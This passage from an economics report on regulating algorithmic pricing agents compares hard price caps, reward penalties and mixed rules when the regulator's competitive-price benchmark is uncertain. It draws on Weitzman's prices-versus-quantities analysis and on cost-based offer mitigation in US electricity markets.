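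These figures describe the incentives, which Garra's agents did not follow closely even with a correct benchmark. Learning could reduce or increase the effect of a benchmark error. An agent that reacts slowly might not change its price in response to a small, mistaken penalty. But an agent that receives the penalty early in training might settle on too low a price and stay there after the regulator corrects the benchmark.

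The experiments also leave out a common type of pricing software. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate demand from past sales and then charge the price that would be best if the estimate were right. It argues that firms are more likely to use such programs than Q-learning, which is slow and costly to train. If the program's model of demand is wrong, prices can rise above the competitive level without punishment or coordination.

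Such a program doesn't learn a value for each price from its rewards, so the firm would have to write the penalty into the calculation that picks the price. The regulator and the program could also both use a demand model that understates how sensitive customers are to price. The benchmark and the firm's price would then both be too high, and the penalty would miss part of the overcharge.

Garra's set-up would need few changes for a first test. The regulator's formula could use benchmarks of 1.30, 1.473 and 1.60 in otherwise identical markets, and marginal cost could rise halfway through some of the runs. The test would also need agents that compete from the start, since those are the agents a low benchmark would harm. Seven runs per condition would be too few, because differences as large as the one between Garra's warning and penalty conditions could still be due to chance.

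## Choosing between a cap and a penalty when the benchmark is uncertain

Suppose a regulator estimates demand correctly in the example market but gets marginal cost wrong by 10%. If it puts the cost at 1.1 instead of 1, its benchmark is 1.563, which is 0.09 too high and leaves a fifth of the range between the Nash and monopoly prices open to collusion. If it puts the cost at 0.9, its benchmark is 1.381, and firms held to that price earn a margin about a fifth smaller than the competitive one.

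The table shows the prices two agents would charge at these benchmarks under a hard cap and under a penalty rate of 0.5. They are the pair that charge 1.775 without a rule. As in the earlier calculations, they find their best price and keep colluding to the same degree.

| Benchmark | Firms compete, either rule | Two agents, cap | Two agents, penalty | Perfect cartel, cap | Perfect cartel, penalty |
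|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.381 | 1.381 | 1.381 | 1.591 | 1.381 | 1.835 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.544 | 1.473 | 1.817 |
| 1.563 | 1.473 | 1.563 | 1.563 | 1.563 | 1.800 |

When the benchmark is too low, competing firms lose 18% of their profit under either rule. The cap works at least as well against collusion as the penalty in every row. If errors of this size were the only problem, there would be no reason to choose a penalty.

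### A cost increase that the benchmark has missed

The penalty begins to help when costs rise and the regulator has not yet noticed. Suppose the benchmark of 1.473 was correct, but both firms' marginal cost has since increased. The firms compete, and the profits are per firm, after any penalty.

| New cost | Correct price | Price under cap | Profit under cap | Price under penalty | Profit under penalty |
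|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.650 | 1.473 | 0.129 | 1.473 | 0.129 |
| 1.4 | 1.818 | 1.473 | 0.034 | 1.758 | 0.091 |
| 1.6 | 1.980 | no sales | 0 | 2.082 | 0.052 |

At a cost of 1.2, the cap and the penalty still give the same result, because the increase is too small to make incurring the penalty worthwhile. At 1.4, the cap leaves the agents almost no profit, while the penalty lets them charge close to the correct price and keep nearly three times as much.

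A benchmark of 1.6 is below cost, so the cap stops sales and the penalty raises the price. Customers' gains, measured as before, are 0.29 without a rule, 0.22 under the penalty and zero under the cap.

An existing benchmark error can worsen the effect of a cost increase or partly offset it. When cost rises to 1.2, the correct price is 1.650. If the benchmark was already too low at 1.381, competing firms charge 1.381 under the cap and 1.490 under the penalty. If it was too high at 1.563, they charge 1.563 under either rule and recover about half of the increase.

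### Bias, random error and delay

A constant bias is the easiest error to correct. If an audit of a few firms shows that the regulator's method always overestimates cost by 10%, the regulator can adjust every later estimate.

Under a cap, random errors in the benchmark lower the average price of competing firms even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.09. Competing firms have to charge the benchmark when it is too low, but they still charge the competitive price of 1.473 when it is too high. Their average price is therefore 1.437, which is 0.036 too low. Colluding firms charge whatever the cap allows, so their average price is 1.473, equal to the competitive price.

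Under the penalty, competing firms that can see the current benchmark also average about 1.437. Firms whose agents can't see it have to choose one price for all possible benchmarks, and would charge slightly less, about 1.42. The programmer can avoid this by giving the agent the benchmark along with past prices.

A regulator can reduce random error in the benchmark by averaging estimates from several quarters, but this introduces a bias if costs are steadily rising or falling. Averaging nine quarterly estimates whose errors are unrelated reduces the standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.03, but the data are then four quarters old on average. If marginal cost rises by 0.02 every quarter, the benchmark will be about 0.07 too low.

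If costs fluctuate without a trend, the delay causes no lasting bias, but it is still harmful because the benchmark is too low when costs are high.

Changing costs also affect how well agents collude. Ballestero (2022), in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, simulated two Q-learning agents that took turns setting prices for identical products. Marginal cost was randomly high or low in each period, and the agents could observe it. They made profits above the competitive level. When the cost differences were modest, they settled on a steady price or on a cycle of price cuts and increases, but when the differences were larger, they engaged only in price wars. Ballestero explains that a low cost gives an agent an incentive to undercut its rival and serve the whole market. If this holds more widely, agents may collude least in the markets where a benchmark goes out of date fastest, so a loose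 rule would do less harm there.

A change in demand can also make a benchmark outdated. In the example market, if the appeal of buying nothing rises from 0 to 0.5, the Nash price falls from 1.473 to 1.400. Agents may not lower their prices in response. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) found that patient Q-learning agents charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak, while less patient ones charged less when demand was strong. The products in Ye's market are identical, so the competitive price there doesn't depend on demand. If two agents in the example market behaved like Ye's patient ones and stayed at 1.775, their overcharge would grow from 0.302 to 0.375, and a regulator using the old benchmark would miss the increase.

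### Weitzman's comparison of orders and charges

The choice between a cap and a penalty resembles one that Weitzman (1974) studied in *Prices vs. Quantities*. He asked whether a regulator should order a firm to produce a fixed amount or set a price and let the firm decide how much to produce. For example, a regulator can require a factory to remove a certain amount of pollution or charge it for each unit it emits. If the regulator knew the factory's costs, the choice wouldn't matter, because for every order there is a price that leads to the same result. But the factory usually finds out its costs only after the regulator has chosen the rule.

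Suppose the regulator expects the best amount of cleaning to be 100 units, where the last unit's cost and benefit are both 10. Each further unit costs 1 more than the one before and brings 3 less benefit. If every unit then costs 1 more than expected, the best amount is 99.75 units. A factory ordered to clean 100 units still cleans 100. A factory paid 10 per unit stops at 99, where the last unit costs 10. The error is therefore three times as large under the price as under the order, and the loss is nine times as large because it grows with the square of the error.

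Now suppose the benefit of each further unit is only 0.5 less than that of the unit before. The best amount after the surprise is 99.33 units. The factory that responds to the price still cleans 99, which is now closer to the best amount than the order is, and the order causes four times as much loss as the price.

Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over an order covers both cases:

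$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\,(C'')^2}\,\big(B''+C''\big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. With each further unit, marginal cost rises by $C''$ and marginal benefit changes by $B''$, which is negative. With a cost error of 1 in either direction, the formula gives −1 for the first example and +0.25 for the second. A larger error makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which rule is better.

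An order is therefore better when missing the target slightly does a lot of harm. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them is inefficient, because some could fly more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster. A price is better when harm grows slowly with the size of the miss and costs vary a lot between firms, since it leads the firms with lower costs to do more of the work.

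### Applying this to prices

Weitzman's terms are confusing here because the regulated variable is itself a price. A hard cap works like his quantity order, because it limits the price whatever the firm's costs are. A reward penalty works like his price, because a firm can still exceed the benchmark if the gain outweighs the penalty. By his logic, a cap is better where the harm from an overcharge grows quickly with its size, and a penalty is better where that harm grows slowly and costs are hard to predict.

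How fast the harm grows depends on what the regulator counts as harm. If it counts only customers' losses, each extra cent of price costs them a cent on every unit they still buy. Total sales in the example market fall only from 0.94 to 0.83 as the price rises from 1.473 to 1.775, so the harm grows almost in proportion to the overcharge, which favors a penalty.

If the regulator instead treats the extra payments as a transfer from customers to firms, the harm is the lost sales to customers who valued the product at more than it cost to make. An extra cent on the price then does over four times as much harm at 1.775 as at 1.473, and seven times as much at the monopoly price, which favors a cap.

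A cap also protects better against the worst case. With a benchmark 0.09 too high, no firm can charge more than 1.563 under the cap, but a perfect cartel charges 1.800 under the half-rate penalty. Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who judges each policy by its worst possible result. The regulator knows how much people want a product and how much their use of it affects others on average, but not whether the people who want it most have the largest effects. The best policy is then a simple limit on quantity, even though the regulator could choose any schedule of payments. If the regulator knows that the people who want it most do have the largest effects, a uniform tax or subsidy can be best.

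Kang's model isn't about collusion, but it suggests that a regulator of pricing agents should consider which firms would pay most to exceed the benchmark. A penalty makes sense if they are mainly firms with high costs, but a cap is safer if they might equally well be colluding.

### Where the analogy fails

In Weitzman's model, a firm that produces less in response to the price must have higher costs, but a firm that pays to exceed a price benchmark may have higher costs or may be colluding. Under the half-rate penalty, competing firms whose cost has risen to 1.4 charge 1.758, and a perfect cartel with a cost of 1 charges 1.817. Both pay the penalty, and the regulator can't tell from the payments which one deserved a higher benchmark.

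Weitzman's firms also adjust to every change in cost, whereas competing firms under the penalty don't respond to small cost increases. A lower penalty rate would let them respond to smaller increases, but it would also be less effective against collusion.

In Weitzman's model, a higher price for cleaning always leads to more cleaning. The most important difference here is that a penalty on units sold raises prices when the benchmark is below marginal cost.

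The competitive margin in the example market is wide, so only a large error puts the benchmark below cost. If customers switched much more readily between products, with $\mu$ at 0.05 instead of 0.25, the Nash price would be 1.10. A 10% cost increase would then bring marginal cost up to that benchmark. After a 20% increase, competing firms would charge 1.40 under the half-rate penalty, when the correct price is 1.30, and a cap of 1.10 would stop them from selling at all.

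Weitzman's regulator also sets the rule once and never revises it. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019) finds that if the regulator does revise its policy and firms can save pollution permits for later, his comparison of prices and quantities depends on how firms expect the policy to change. Pricing agents have no permits to save, but the ratchet effect described earlier gives firms a reason to change today's prices if they expect the regulator to revise the benchmark.

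### Combining a free band, a rising penalty and a ceiling

Weitzman compared only two simple rules, and a regulator can do better with a richer one, as Kaplow and Shavell pointed out. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) explains why such a rule works for a single polluter. If the charge for each further unit of pollution equals the harm that unit does, the firm cleans up until the next unit would cost more to remove than the harm it causes. This is the right amount whatever the firm's costs are, so the regulator doesn't need to know them.

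When several firms face the same rising schedule, they pay different rates for their last unit, so some clean too much and others too little. Kennedy and colleagues find that the best common schedule is steeper when the regulator is less sure about the industry's costs and flatter when firms differ in ways the regulator can see. A regulator of pricing agents could deal with such differences more directly by giving each firm its own benchmark.

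Weitzman's *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978) also goes beyond the choice between two rules. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the best reward combines a price with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. If firms' uncertainties are unrelated to one another, the penalty's weight should equal the rate at which marginal benefits fall.

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a different mixture for pollution, combining tradable licenses with charges. Licenses fix the total amount of pollution in normal conditions. If cleaning is very expensive, firms can pay a charge to pollute beyond their licenses, so the price of a license never rises above the charge. A subsidy for unused licenses can keep the price from falling too low. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2020) support mixtures of this kind in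 *Quantities with Prices*, where they find that a permit supply that responds to price is more efficient than a fixed cap or a fixed tax when costs are uncertain.

For pricing agents, the free allowance becomes a band above the benchmark where no penalty applies. Trading has no good equivalent, because firms that bought and sold rights to charge more could easily use the trades to coordinate.

Suppose the regulator's benchmark is 1.473 and it doesn't penalize prices up to 1.563. Above that, the penalty rate rises from zero by 2 percentage points for every 0.01 of price, reaching 20% at 1.663. As before, the penalty takes that share of the excess on each unit sold, but the excess is now measured from 1.563. The table compares this mixed rule with simpler ones.

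| | No rule | Cap at 1.473 | Half-rate penalty above 1.473 | Cap at 1.563 | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete, cost 1.0 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.473 |
| Firms compete, cost 1.2 | 1.650 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 1.563 | 1.597 |
| Firms compete, cost 1.4 | 1.818 | 1.473 | 1.758 | 1.563 | 1.674 |
| Two agents, cost 1.0 | 1.775 | 1.473 | 1.544 | 1.563 | 1.642 |
| Perfect cartel, cost 1.0 | 1.925 | 1.473 | 1.817 | 1.563 | 1.719 |

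The mixed rule is best for competing firms after a moderate cost increase. At a cost of 1.2, they can raise their prices by about 70% of the amount they would without a rule, whereas under the half-rate penalty they cannot raise them at all. The mixed rule also holds a perfect cartel to a much lower price than the half-rate penalty does. But the two agents keep more than half of their original overcharge, and every other rule in the table does better against them. A cap at 1.563 is much simpler and stricter with both kinds of collusion, but it leaves firms with less profit when their costs rise a lot. At a cost of 1.4, each competing firm earns 0.075 under that cap and 0.110 under the mixed rule.

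The regulator can add a ceiling far above the benchmark to the mixed rule. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2018) similarly recommends setting the price ceiling for pollution permits above the estimated best tax, because that estimate is uncertain. For pricing agents, a reasonable ceiling is the competitive price at the highest cost the regulator thinks plausible before its next update. If that cost is 1.4, the ceiling is 1.82. This ceiling would not affect agents that settle at 1.775, so it can't replace the penalty. It is most useful early in training, when an agent hasn't yet learned how the penalty reduces its reward and still picks prices at random, up to 1.970 on the usual grid.

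The ceiling doesn't help when the benchmark is far too low. Once marginal cost passes about 1.69, no price earns a positive reward under this mixed rule, and an agent that has to keep selling will choose the highest price available. The firm therefore needs a quick way to have its benchmark revised, or the regulator has to stop the penalty rate from rising beyond some level.

### How wide the free band should be

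A wider band wrongly penalises fewer prices but allows more collusion. This trade-off is easiest to calculate for a hard cap at the top of the band. Suppose again that the benchmark is right on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.09.

| Width of band | How often the cap is below the competitive price | Average price cut for competing firms | Average overcharge left to the two agents |
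|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.036 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 16% | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 0.18 | 2% | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| 0.27 | 0.1% | below 0.001 | 0.25 |

Widening the band to 0.09 removes most of the harm to competing firms. Widening it further to 0.18 removes little more, but lets the two agents charge almost 0.09 more. Without any rule they overcharge by 0.302, so a band of 0.27 makes the cap nearly useless against them. Garra's penalty for language-model agents barely penalizes prices in the first fifth of the range, so it in effect has a band of about 0.09.

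The best width depends on $s$, the share of markets where sellers collude, and $k$, the harm from a price that is 0.01 too low relative to the harm from one that is 0.01 too high. Customers like low prices at first, so $k$ mainly reflects the risk that firms leave or stop investing.

Now widen the band slightly. When the cap is above the competitive price, this does harm only in the share $s$ of markets, because competing firms don't use the extra room. When the cap is below the competitive price, it helps in every market. If $F$ is the probability that the cap is too low, the harm and the benefit balance when $s(1-F)=kF$, so the best band is the one for which

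$$F=\frac{s}{s+k}$$

If sellers collude in half of the markets and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best band is 0.04, at which the cap is too low a third of the time. If they collude in only a tenth of the markets, the best band is 0.12. If a price that is too low does three times as much harm as one that is too high, the best band is 0.10 when sellers collude in half of the markets and 0.17 when they collude in a tenth.

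The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the error and that the cap stays below the price colluding firms would choose anyway. The regulator also has to guess $s$. But the best width for the band is proportional to the standard deviation, whatever $s$ and $k$ are, so a regulator that halves its random error can halve both the width and the overcharge it tolerates.

Work on ordinary price controls suggests the same. *Rationed price controls and “prices versus quantities”* (2022) gives an example where a price control causes a shortage and the product doesn't always go to those who value it most. The best control in that example is always above the price at which the regulator expects supply to equal demand.

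### Which markets suit which rule

A hard cap with a modest band suits a market where costs are stable or follow a published index, because the benchmark then rarely falls far below the competitive price. The cap works however strongly the firms collude. It also suits markets with thin margins, where a penalty on units sold can easily backfire. In the market with $\mu$ at 0.05, the competitive price is 1.10 and the monopoly price is 1.89. A cap of 1.25 would leave room for a large cost increase and still rule out about four-fifths of the possible overcharge.

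A penalty makes more sense than a cap where costs can jump between updates, firms' costs change independently of one another, and customers would suffer badly if sellers withdrew. It needs a competitive margin wide enough that the benchmark will almost certainly stay above cost. It also works better against agents that collude only partly than against a perfect cartel.

If competing sellers could barely survive a lower price, the regulator should widen the band under either rule. If costs are so unpredictable that the band must be as wide as the likely overcharge, neither rule can remove much of the overcharge, and better cost data would help more than a different penalty.

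## Electricity markets, where offers are held to estimated costs

Operators of American wholesale electricity markets have limited sellers' prices since the late 1990s, partly by comparing those prices with each power plant's estimated costs. Sellers send the regional operator offers stating the price at which they would supply each quantity. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand. It then pays every accepted plant in the same location the same price, roughly the offer of the last plant it needed. Plants with lower costs earn a margin that helps pay for their construction.

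This works well while many plants compete. But when the power lines into an area are full, the operator may need a particular plant in that area, and that plant could charge almost anything. Operators therefore keep a benchmark for each plant, called a reference level in New York and a default energy bid in California. The benchmark estimates the plant's own marginal cost, not the market's Nash price.

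### Estimating one plant's cost

CAISO's *Market Power Mitigation Procedures* (2026), part of the California operator's tariff, gives this calculation for a gas plant:

1. The owner reports how much fuel the plant burns per megawatt-hour (MWh) at between two and 11 levels of output. This ratio is the heat rate.
2. The operator works out how much extra fuel the plant needs for each extra MWh.
3. It multiplies that amount by a published gas price.
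4. It adds grid charges, maintenance and, where they apply, the cost of carbon allowances.
5. It raises the total by 10% for most plants, and adds an opportunity cost for plants that can run only a limited number of hours.

Suppose a gas plant burns 9 million British thermal units (MMBtu) per MWh at an output of 100 megawatts and 8 at 200 megawatts. It uses 900 MMBtu an hour at the lower output and 1,600 at the higher, so the extra 100 MWh take 700 MMBtu, or 7 MMBtu per MWh. With gas at $5 per MMBtu and other costs of $15 per MWh, marginal cost is 7 × 5 + 15 = $50 per MWh and the default energy bid is $55. If the operator used the average heat rate of 8 instead, it would overestimate marginal cost by 10%.

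One of the other methods owners can choose takes market prices at the plant's location from the periods when it ran over the previous 90 days, and averages the lowest quarter of them. This makes the benchmark hard to push up. If a plant runs for the same number of hours every day, prices have to stay high for more than 67 days before any of them enter the lowest quarter. The benchmark is just as slow to follow a real increase in cost. CAISO also requires that at least half of the plant's output in those 90 days came from periods when it faced competition, so an owner can't easily build the benchmark from prices it set as a local monopolist.

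A plant can also negotiate its benchmark with the operator. If they can't agree within 60 days, the plant can take its proposal to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates these markets.

### Testing an offer

NYISO, New York's grid operator, allows a plant to offer well above its reference level before intervening. Outside areas with special rules, the conduct test in its tariff flags an offer that exceeds the reference level by more than 300% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. Offers below $25 are exempt.

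| Reference level | Highest offer that passes | Markup allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | 300% |
| $50 | $150 | 200% |
| $100 | $200 | 100% |
| $500 | $600 | 20% |

The allowance is very generous for cheap plants and fairly tight for expensive ones. It also magnifies errors in low reference levels. When the reference level is below about $33, the limit is four times that level, so an estimate that is $5 too high raises the limit by $20.

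An offer that fails the conduct test may still do no harm, so the operator also applies an impact test, which checks the offer's effect on the market price. Suppose an area needs 290 MWh in an hour and has three plants that can each produce 100 MWh. Their marginal costs per MWh are $40 for plant A, $50 for B and $60 for C, and the reference levels match these costs. If all three offer their cost, the price is $60. If B offers $190, the operator still needs 90 MWh from it, and the price rises to $190.

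The operator calculates the price both ways and finds a difference of $130. If the rule allows an effect of up to $50, B's offer fails the test, and the operator replaces it with the reference level of $50. The price returns to $60, which B receives too. Now add plant D, which has the same capacity and a cost of $65. If B offers $190, the operator buys from D instead and the price is $65, compared with $60 if B had offered its cost. The effect is $5, so the operator does not replace B's offer.

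The impact test can miss collusion if the operator replaces offers one at a time. Suppose demand in the four-plant area rises to 390 MWh, and B and D both offer $190. If the operator replaces only one of these offers, the other still sets the price at $190, so each appears harmless on its own. Replacing both lowers the price to $65. To catch joint conduct, the operator has to replace all the suspect offers at once.

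California's operator first checks whether the limits on its power lines leave enough competition in an area, instead of starting with a plant's offer. Where they don't, it can replace the offer with the default energy bid. The main room for pricing above estimated cost is then the 10% margin, which is $5 for a plant with a cost of $50, compared with $100 for the same plant in New York.

### What the slack allows

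In the three-plant example, B passes New York's conduct test by offering $150. The price is then also $150, or $90 above the competitive level. B sells 90 MWh at a margin of $100 and earns $9,000 an hour, compared with $1,000 if it had offered its cost.

New York's independent market monitor describes a similar problem in practice. In *Quarterly Report on the New York ISO Electricity Markets*, Patton, LeeVanSchaick and colleagues (2025) judged the state's energy markets competitive overall in the third quarter of 2025, but reported that the loose thresholds let plants in several areas outside New York City make offers significantly above their estimated marginal costs. Much tighter thresholds of $10 or 10% apply in those areas only when the operator starts a plant to secure local reserves. Under that rule, B could offer at most $60 and could not raise the price.

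Patton and colleagues report that some plants could raise their offers in this way because the operator needed them to relieve overloaded lines. These plants received nearly $1 million in extra payments that quarter, about 5% of the $19.1 million that the operator paid statewide to guarantee that plants recovered their offers. Part of the $1 million covered real costs, and the figure excludes what customers paid through higher market prices, so it isn't an estimate of the overcharge. The monitors suggest that tighter thresholds may be warranted in some of these areas.

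The limit applies only to offer prices, so a company with several plants can still raise the market price by keeping one of them off the market. CAISO treats a false claim that a plant has broken down as a separate kind of misconduct. A pricing agent that also controls stock could similarly get around a price cap by holding back stock.

### What a learning bidder would face

Suppose a pricing agent makes B's offers and learns from the profit. The rules give it these rewards:

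| B's offer | What the operator does | Market price | B's sales (MWh) | B's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Accepts it | $60 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $100 | Accepts it | $100 | 90 | $4,500 |
| $150 | Accepts it | $150 | 90 | $9,000 |
| $160 | Replaces it with $50 | $60 | 100 | $1,000 |

For a plant without competition, the best offer is exactly at the limit. An agent that tries offers at random should find it easily, because going $10 over the limit costs it $8,000. The threshold is meant to leave room for honest errors, but it becomes a target for such a plant.

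Clipping the $160 offer to $150 would let B keep its $9,000. Replacing the offer with the reference level makes excessive offers unprofitable even without a fine.

The agent can aim for the limit only if it knows the limit. Suppose random errors make B's reference level $40 half the time and $60 the other half, so the limit is either $140 or $160. An agent that sees the reference level charges up to the limit, for an average price of $150. An agent that can't see it does better by always offering $140, which earns $8,100 an hour, than by always offering $160, which earns $9,900 half the time and $1,000 otherwise, or $5,450 on average. Hiding the reference level therefore lowers the average price by $10 in this example. But the owner of a plant with unusually high costs would also have to guess what the plant may charge, and could fairly object.

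If the operator consistently overestimates B's cost by $20, the limit and the price both rise to $170. If it underestimates B's cost by $20, the limit falls to $120. Even if the operator then replaces B's offer with $30, B loses nothing, because C still sets the price at $60. An estimate that is too low hurts a plant mainly when that plant sets the price, or when the operator has also underestimated its competitors' costs, as can happen when the price of gas rises suddenly.

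### When fuel prices outrun the estimate

For its day-ahead market, CAISO normally uses gas prices reported between 8 and 9 a.m. on the day before the power is delivered. A plant that buys gas later may pay much more. Suppose the index price of gas is $10, but the plant with a heat rate of 7 and other costs of $15 has to pay $20. Its default energy bid is (7 × 10 + 15) × 1.1 = $93.50, but its real cost is $155. If it has to sell at that bid, it loses $61.50 on every MWh. The 10% margin would have covered a gas price of up to about $11.20.

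New York's $100 allowance covers a larger error, about $14 per MMBtu for the same plant. That is enough in normal weather but can be too little in a severe winter storm, when pipelines fill up and gas prices rise. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, gas for New York's plants cost between $50 and $200 per MMBtu, according to NYISO, with reports of quotes above $300. The Cape Gazette, a regional newspaper, reported an average of about $140 for gas supplying the eastern grid during the freeze. In January 2025, the average in New York City was $19.42.

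The next table gives the cost of fuel alone at these prices, for the plant above and for a less efficient one.

| Gas price per MMBtu | Fuel cost per MWh, heat rate of 7 | Fuel cost per MWh, heat rate of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $35 | $50 |
| $19.42 | $136 | $194 |
| $50 | $350 | $500 |
| $140 | $980 | $1,400 |
| $200 | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| $300 | $2,100 | $3,000 |

Not every plant paid these prices. Nearly half of New York's generating fleet can burn either gas or oil, so a benchmark based on gas can also be too high. Suppose gas costs $100 and oil costs $25 for the same amount of energy. The benchmark would put the fuel cost of a plant with a heat rate of 7 at $700, when the plant could run on oil for $175. In a storm, the operator has to know which fuel each plant is burning and what it costs.

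Operators have added ways to correct an estimate that is too low. In California, a plant can ask for a higher benchmark before the market runs, and the operator's January 2025 filing (CAISO, 2025) dealt with recovering fuel costs afterwards. These corrections can still lead to disputes. RTO Insider's trade news page *Commitment Cost and Default Energy Bid Enhancements (CCDEBE)* reports that FERC approved a $528,000 settlement over fuel costs between the California operator and the energy trader EDF Trading.

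### FERC's rule for offers above $1,000

Besides the benchmarks for individual plants, the markets have a general limit on offers. All six operators under FERC's jurisdiction once capped offers at $1,000 per MWh. This cap was far above normal costs, but gas prices in the unusually cold winter of 2013–14 showed that it could be too low. FERC's *Offer Caps in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (Order 831, 2016) cites one company's account of a fully documented offer of $1,724 in 2014 from a plant in PJM, the market that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest.

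FERC had dealt with the problem through temporary exceptions. In early 2014 it first let PJM pay plants separately for costs above the cap, then let the plants include those costs in their offers. It approved more exceptions for PJM or MISO, a Midwestern operator, in each of the next two winters. In Order 831 it concluded that this was no longer a reasonable way to run the markets. A plant with costs above the cap might have to run at a loss, and plants without a duty to make offers had a reason not to offer power when it was most needed.

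The cap also hid differences in cost. If one plant costs $1,200 per MWh to run and another $1,700, both have to offer $1,000, so the operator can't tell them apart by price. It may then choose the more expensive one and waste $500 on every MWh.

Order 831 lets the ceiling rise with a plant's verified cost, but only up to a point:

| Situation | Offer the operator may use to set the market price | Extra payment if the plant runs |
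|---|---|---|
| Cost is $800 | Up to $1,000 | None under this rule |
| Cost is $1,400, verified in time | $1,400 | None needed |
| Cost is $1,400, verified only afterwards | The unverified part doesn't count | Covers the verified cost |
| Cost is $2,300, verified in time | $2,000 | Covers the verified cost |

An operator can therefore limit a high-cost plant's effect on the market price without making the plant sell at a loss, which is a practical advantage over the simple hard cap.

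The main argument was about who should pay when costs exceed $1,000. Suppose customers use 30,000 MWh in an hour and the last 100 MWh come from a plant with a cost of $1,400 per MWh. The operator can raise the price to $1,400 for everyone, or keep it at $1,000 and pay that plant the other $400 per MWh separately. If all customers pay the hourly price, the first method costs them an extra $12 million and the second only $40,000. Large industrial customers called the difference a windfall for the other plants. Several groups added that most customers hardly respond to the hourly price.

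FERC chose the market price in most cases. A high price encourages customers to use less and plants to produce more, and it shows investors where new supply would be profitable. The separate payment has none of these effects, because only the owner of the plant being paid sees the high cost.

But when one plant's cost sets the market price, any error in that cost raises or lowers the market price too. If the plant reports $1,540 instead of $1,400 and the operator accepts it, customers pay an extra $4.2 million in the hour. With a separate payment to the plant, the extra would be $14,000. FERC therefore requires the operator to verify a cost above $1,000 before it can affect the price. It added the $2,000 limit because operators may know too little about a plant's costs, especially its expected costs, while gas prices are moving quickly.

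Some commenters on the proposal pointed out that firms can influence their own benchmarks. Industrial customers argued that a plant owner with guaranteed cost recovery has no reason to look for cheaper gas. Potomac Economics, which monitors the New York market, warned that without an absolute limit on offers, plant owners could bid gas prices up to extraordinary levels. A published gas index is hard for one buyer to move, but it offers less protection when all the plants in a region need the same scarce fuel and their owners know they will recover its cost.

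Parties also disagreed about how often the problem would arise. CAISO said that $1,000 was far above any reasonable cost in California, and other critics called the winter of 2013–14 an anomaly. FERC applied the rule everywhere, partly to keep caps the same in neighboring markets, and FERC (2020) accepted California's version. Winter Storm Fern suggests that very high gas prices are at least a recurring problem in the East. The Niskanen Center's *Winter Storm Fern's impact on the price of power* notes that two earlier winter storms, Uri and Elliott, also caused large increases.

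The $1,000 threshold still allows high markups in normal weather. PJM's market monitor told FERC that only 0.17% of PJM offers in 2015 were above $400, and saw no reason not to lower the threshold to $500. A plant with a cost of $50 could charge many times that and stay below either threshold, so most of the time customers depend on competition and on the tests for individual plants.

### Simulating the competitive price of a whole market

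Economists can also use estimated plant costs to calculate the competitive price for an entire market. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) did this for California in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*. They calculated the marginal cost of each fossil-fuel plant and ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive. They then found the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand, after allowing for imports and for sources such as nuclear and hydroelectric power. That cost is the competitive price, meaning the market price if no company could influence it.

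Plant breakdowns make the competitive price harder to estimate. Suppose demand is 180 MWh and three plants can each supply 100, at costs of $40, $60 and $150 per MWh. If the cheapest plant breaks down 10% of the time, the competitive price is $60 in 90% of hours and $150 in the rest, which averages $69. An analyst who assumes the cheapest plant always supplies 90 MWh would estimate $60 in every hour and mistake the $9 difference for market power. Borenstein and colleagues avoided this error by simulating random breakdowns many times and averaging the resulting prices.

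They found that prices were close to competitive in low-demand months during the first two years, but well above competitive levels in the summers. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in summer 1999 to $8.98 billion in summer 2000. They attributed 59% of the increase to market power and the rest to higher production costs and the profits that low-cost plants would have earned even under competition.

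Comparing prices with marginal costs can still show an overcharge where there is none. If a 100-megawatt plant costs $10,000 to start and runs for only two hours, it has to earn $50 per MWh above its running cost to break even. An analyst who leaves out the start-up cost would count that $50 as an overcharge.

### Why other markets are harder

A few engineering measurements and a published fuel price account for most of a gas plant's marginal cost. One MWh is also the same as any other at a given time and place, so the operator doesn't need to estimate how much customers prefer one seller to another. In the two-firm example market, by contrast, a regulator that knew the cost exactly would still have to find the competitive margin.

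Electricity operators also run the market, so they see every offer before they set the price and can calculate what would happen if one offer were lower. Because a plant receives the market price, it usually still earns a margin when its offer is held to marginal cost, whereas an online shop under the same rule would earn none.

Even within electricity, the method gets much weaker when the main cost isn't fuel. Water that a hydroelectric plant uses today can't produce power next month, so the plant's cost includes the price it could have earned by waiting. CAISO sets the default bid of a hydroelectric plant with storage to the highest of three figures, one of which is 1.4 times the highest of several current and expected power prices. If the highest of those prices is $80, the default bid is at least $112.

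Hotels and airlines are more like that plant than like a gas plant, because selling a room or a seat today means giving up the chance to sell it later at a higher price. A regulator would have to estimate that cost from expected market prices, which pricing agents may already have raised.

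## Constraints that do not need a competitive price

A regulator that can't estimate the competitive price could instead regulate how an agent reacts to its rival, how well it uses its own sales data, how it learns, or which sellers customers see. These methods also need information, often the same cost or demand information that was hard to get for the benchmark.

### Penalizing retaliation

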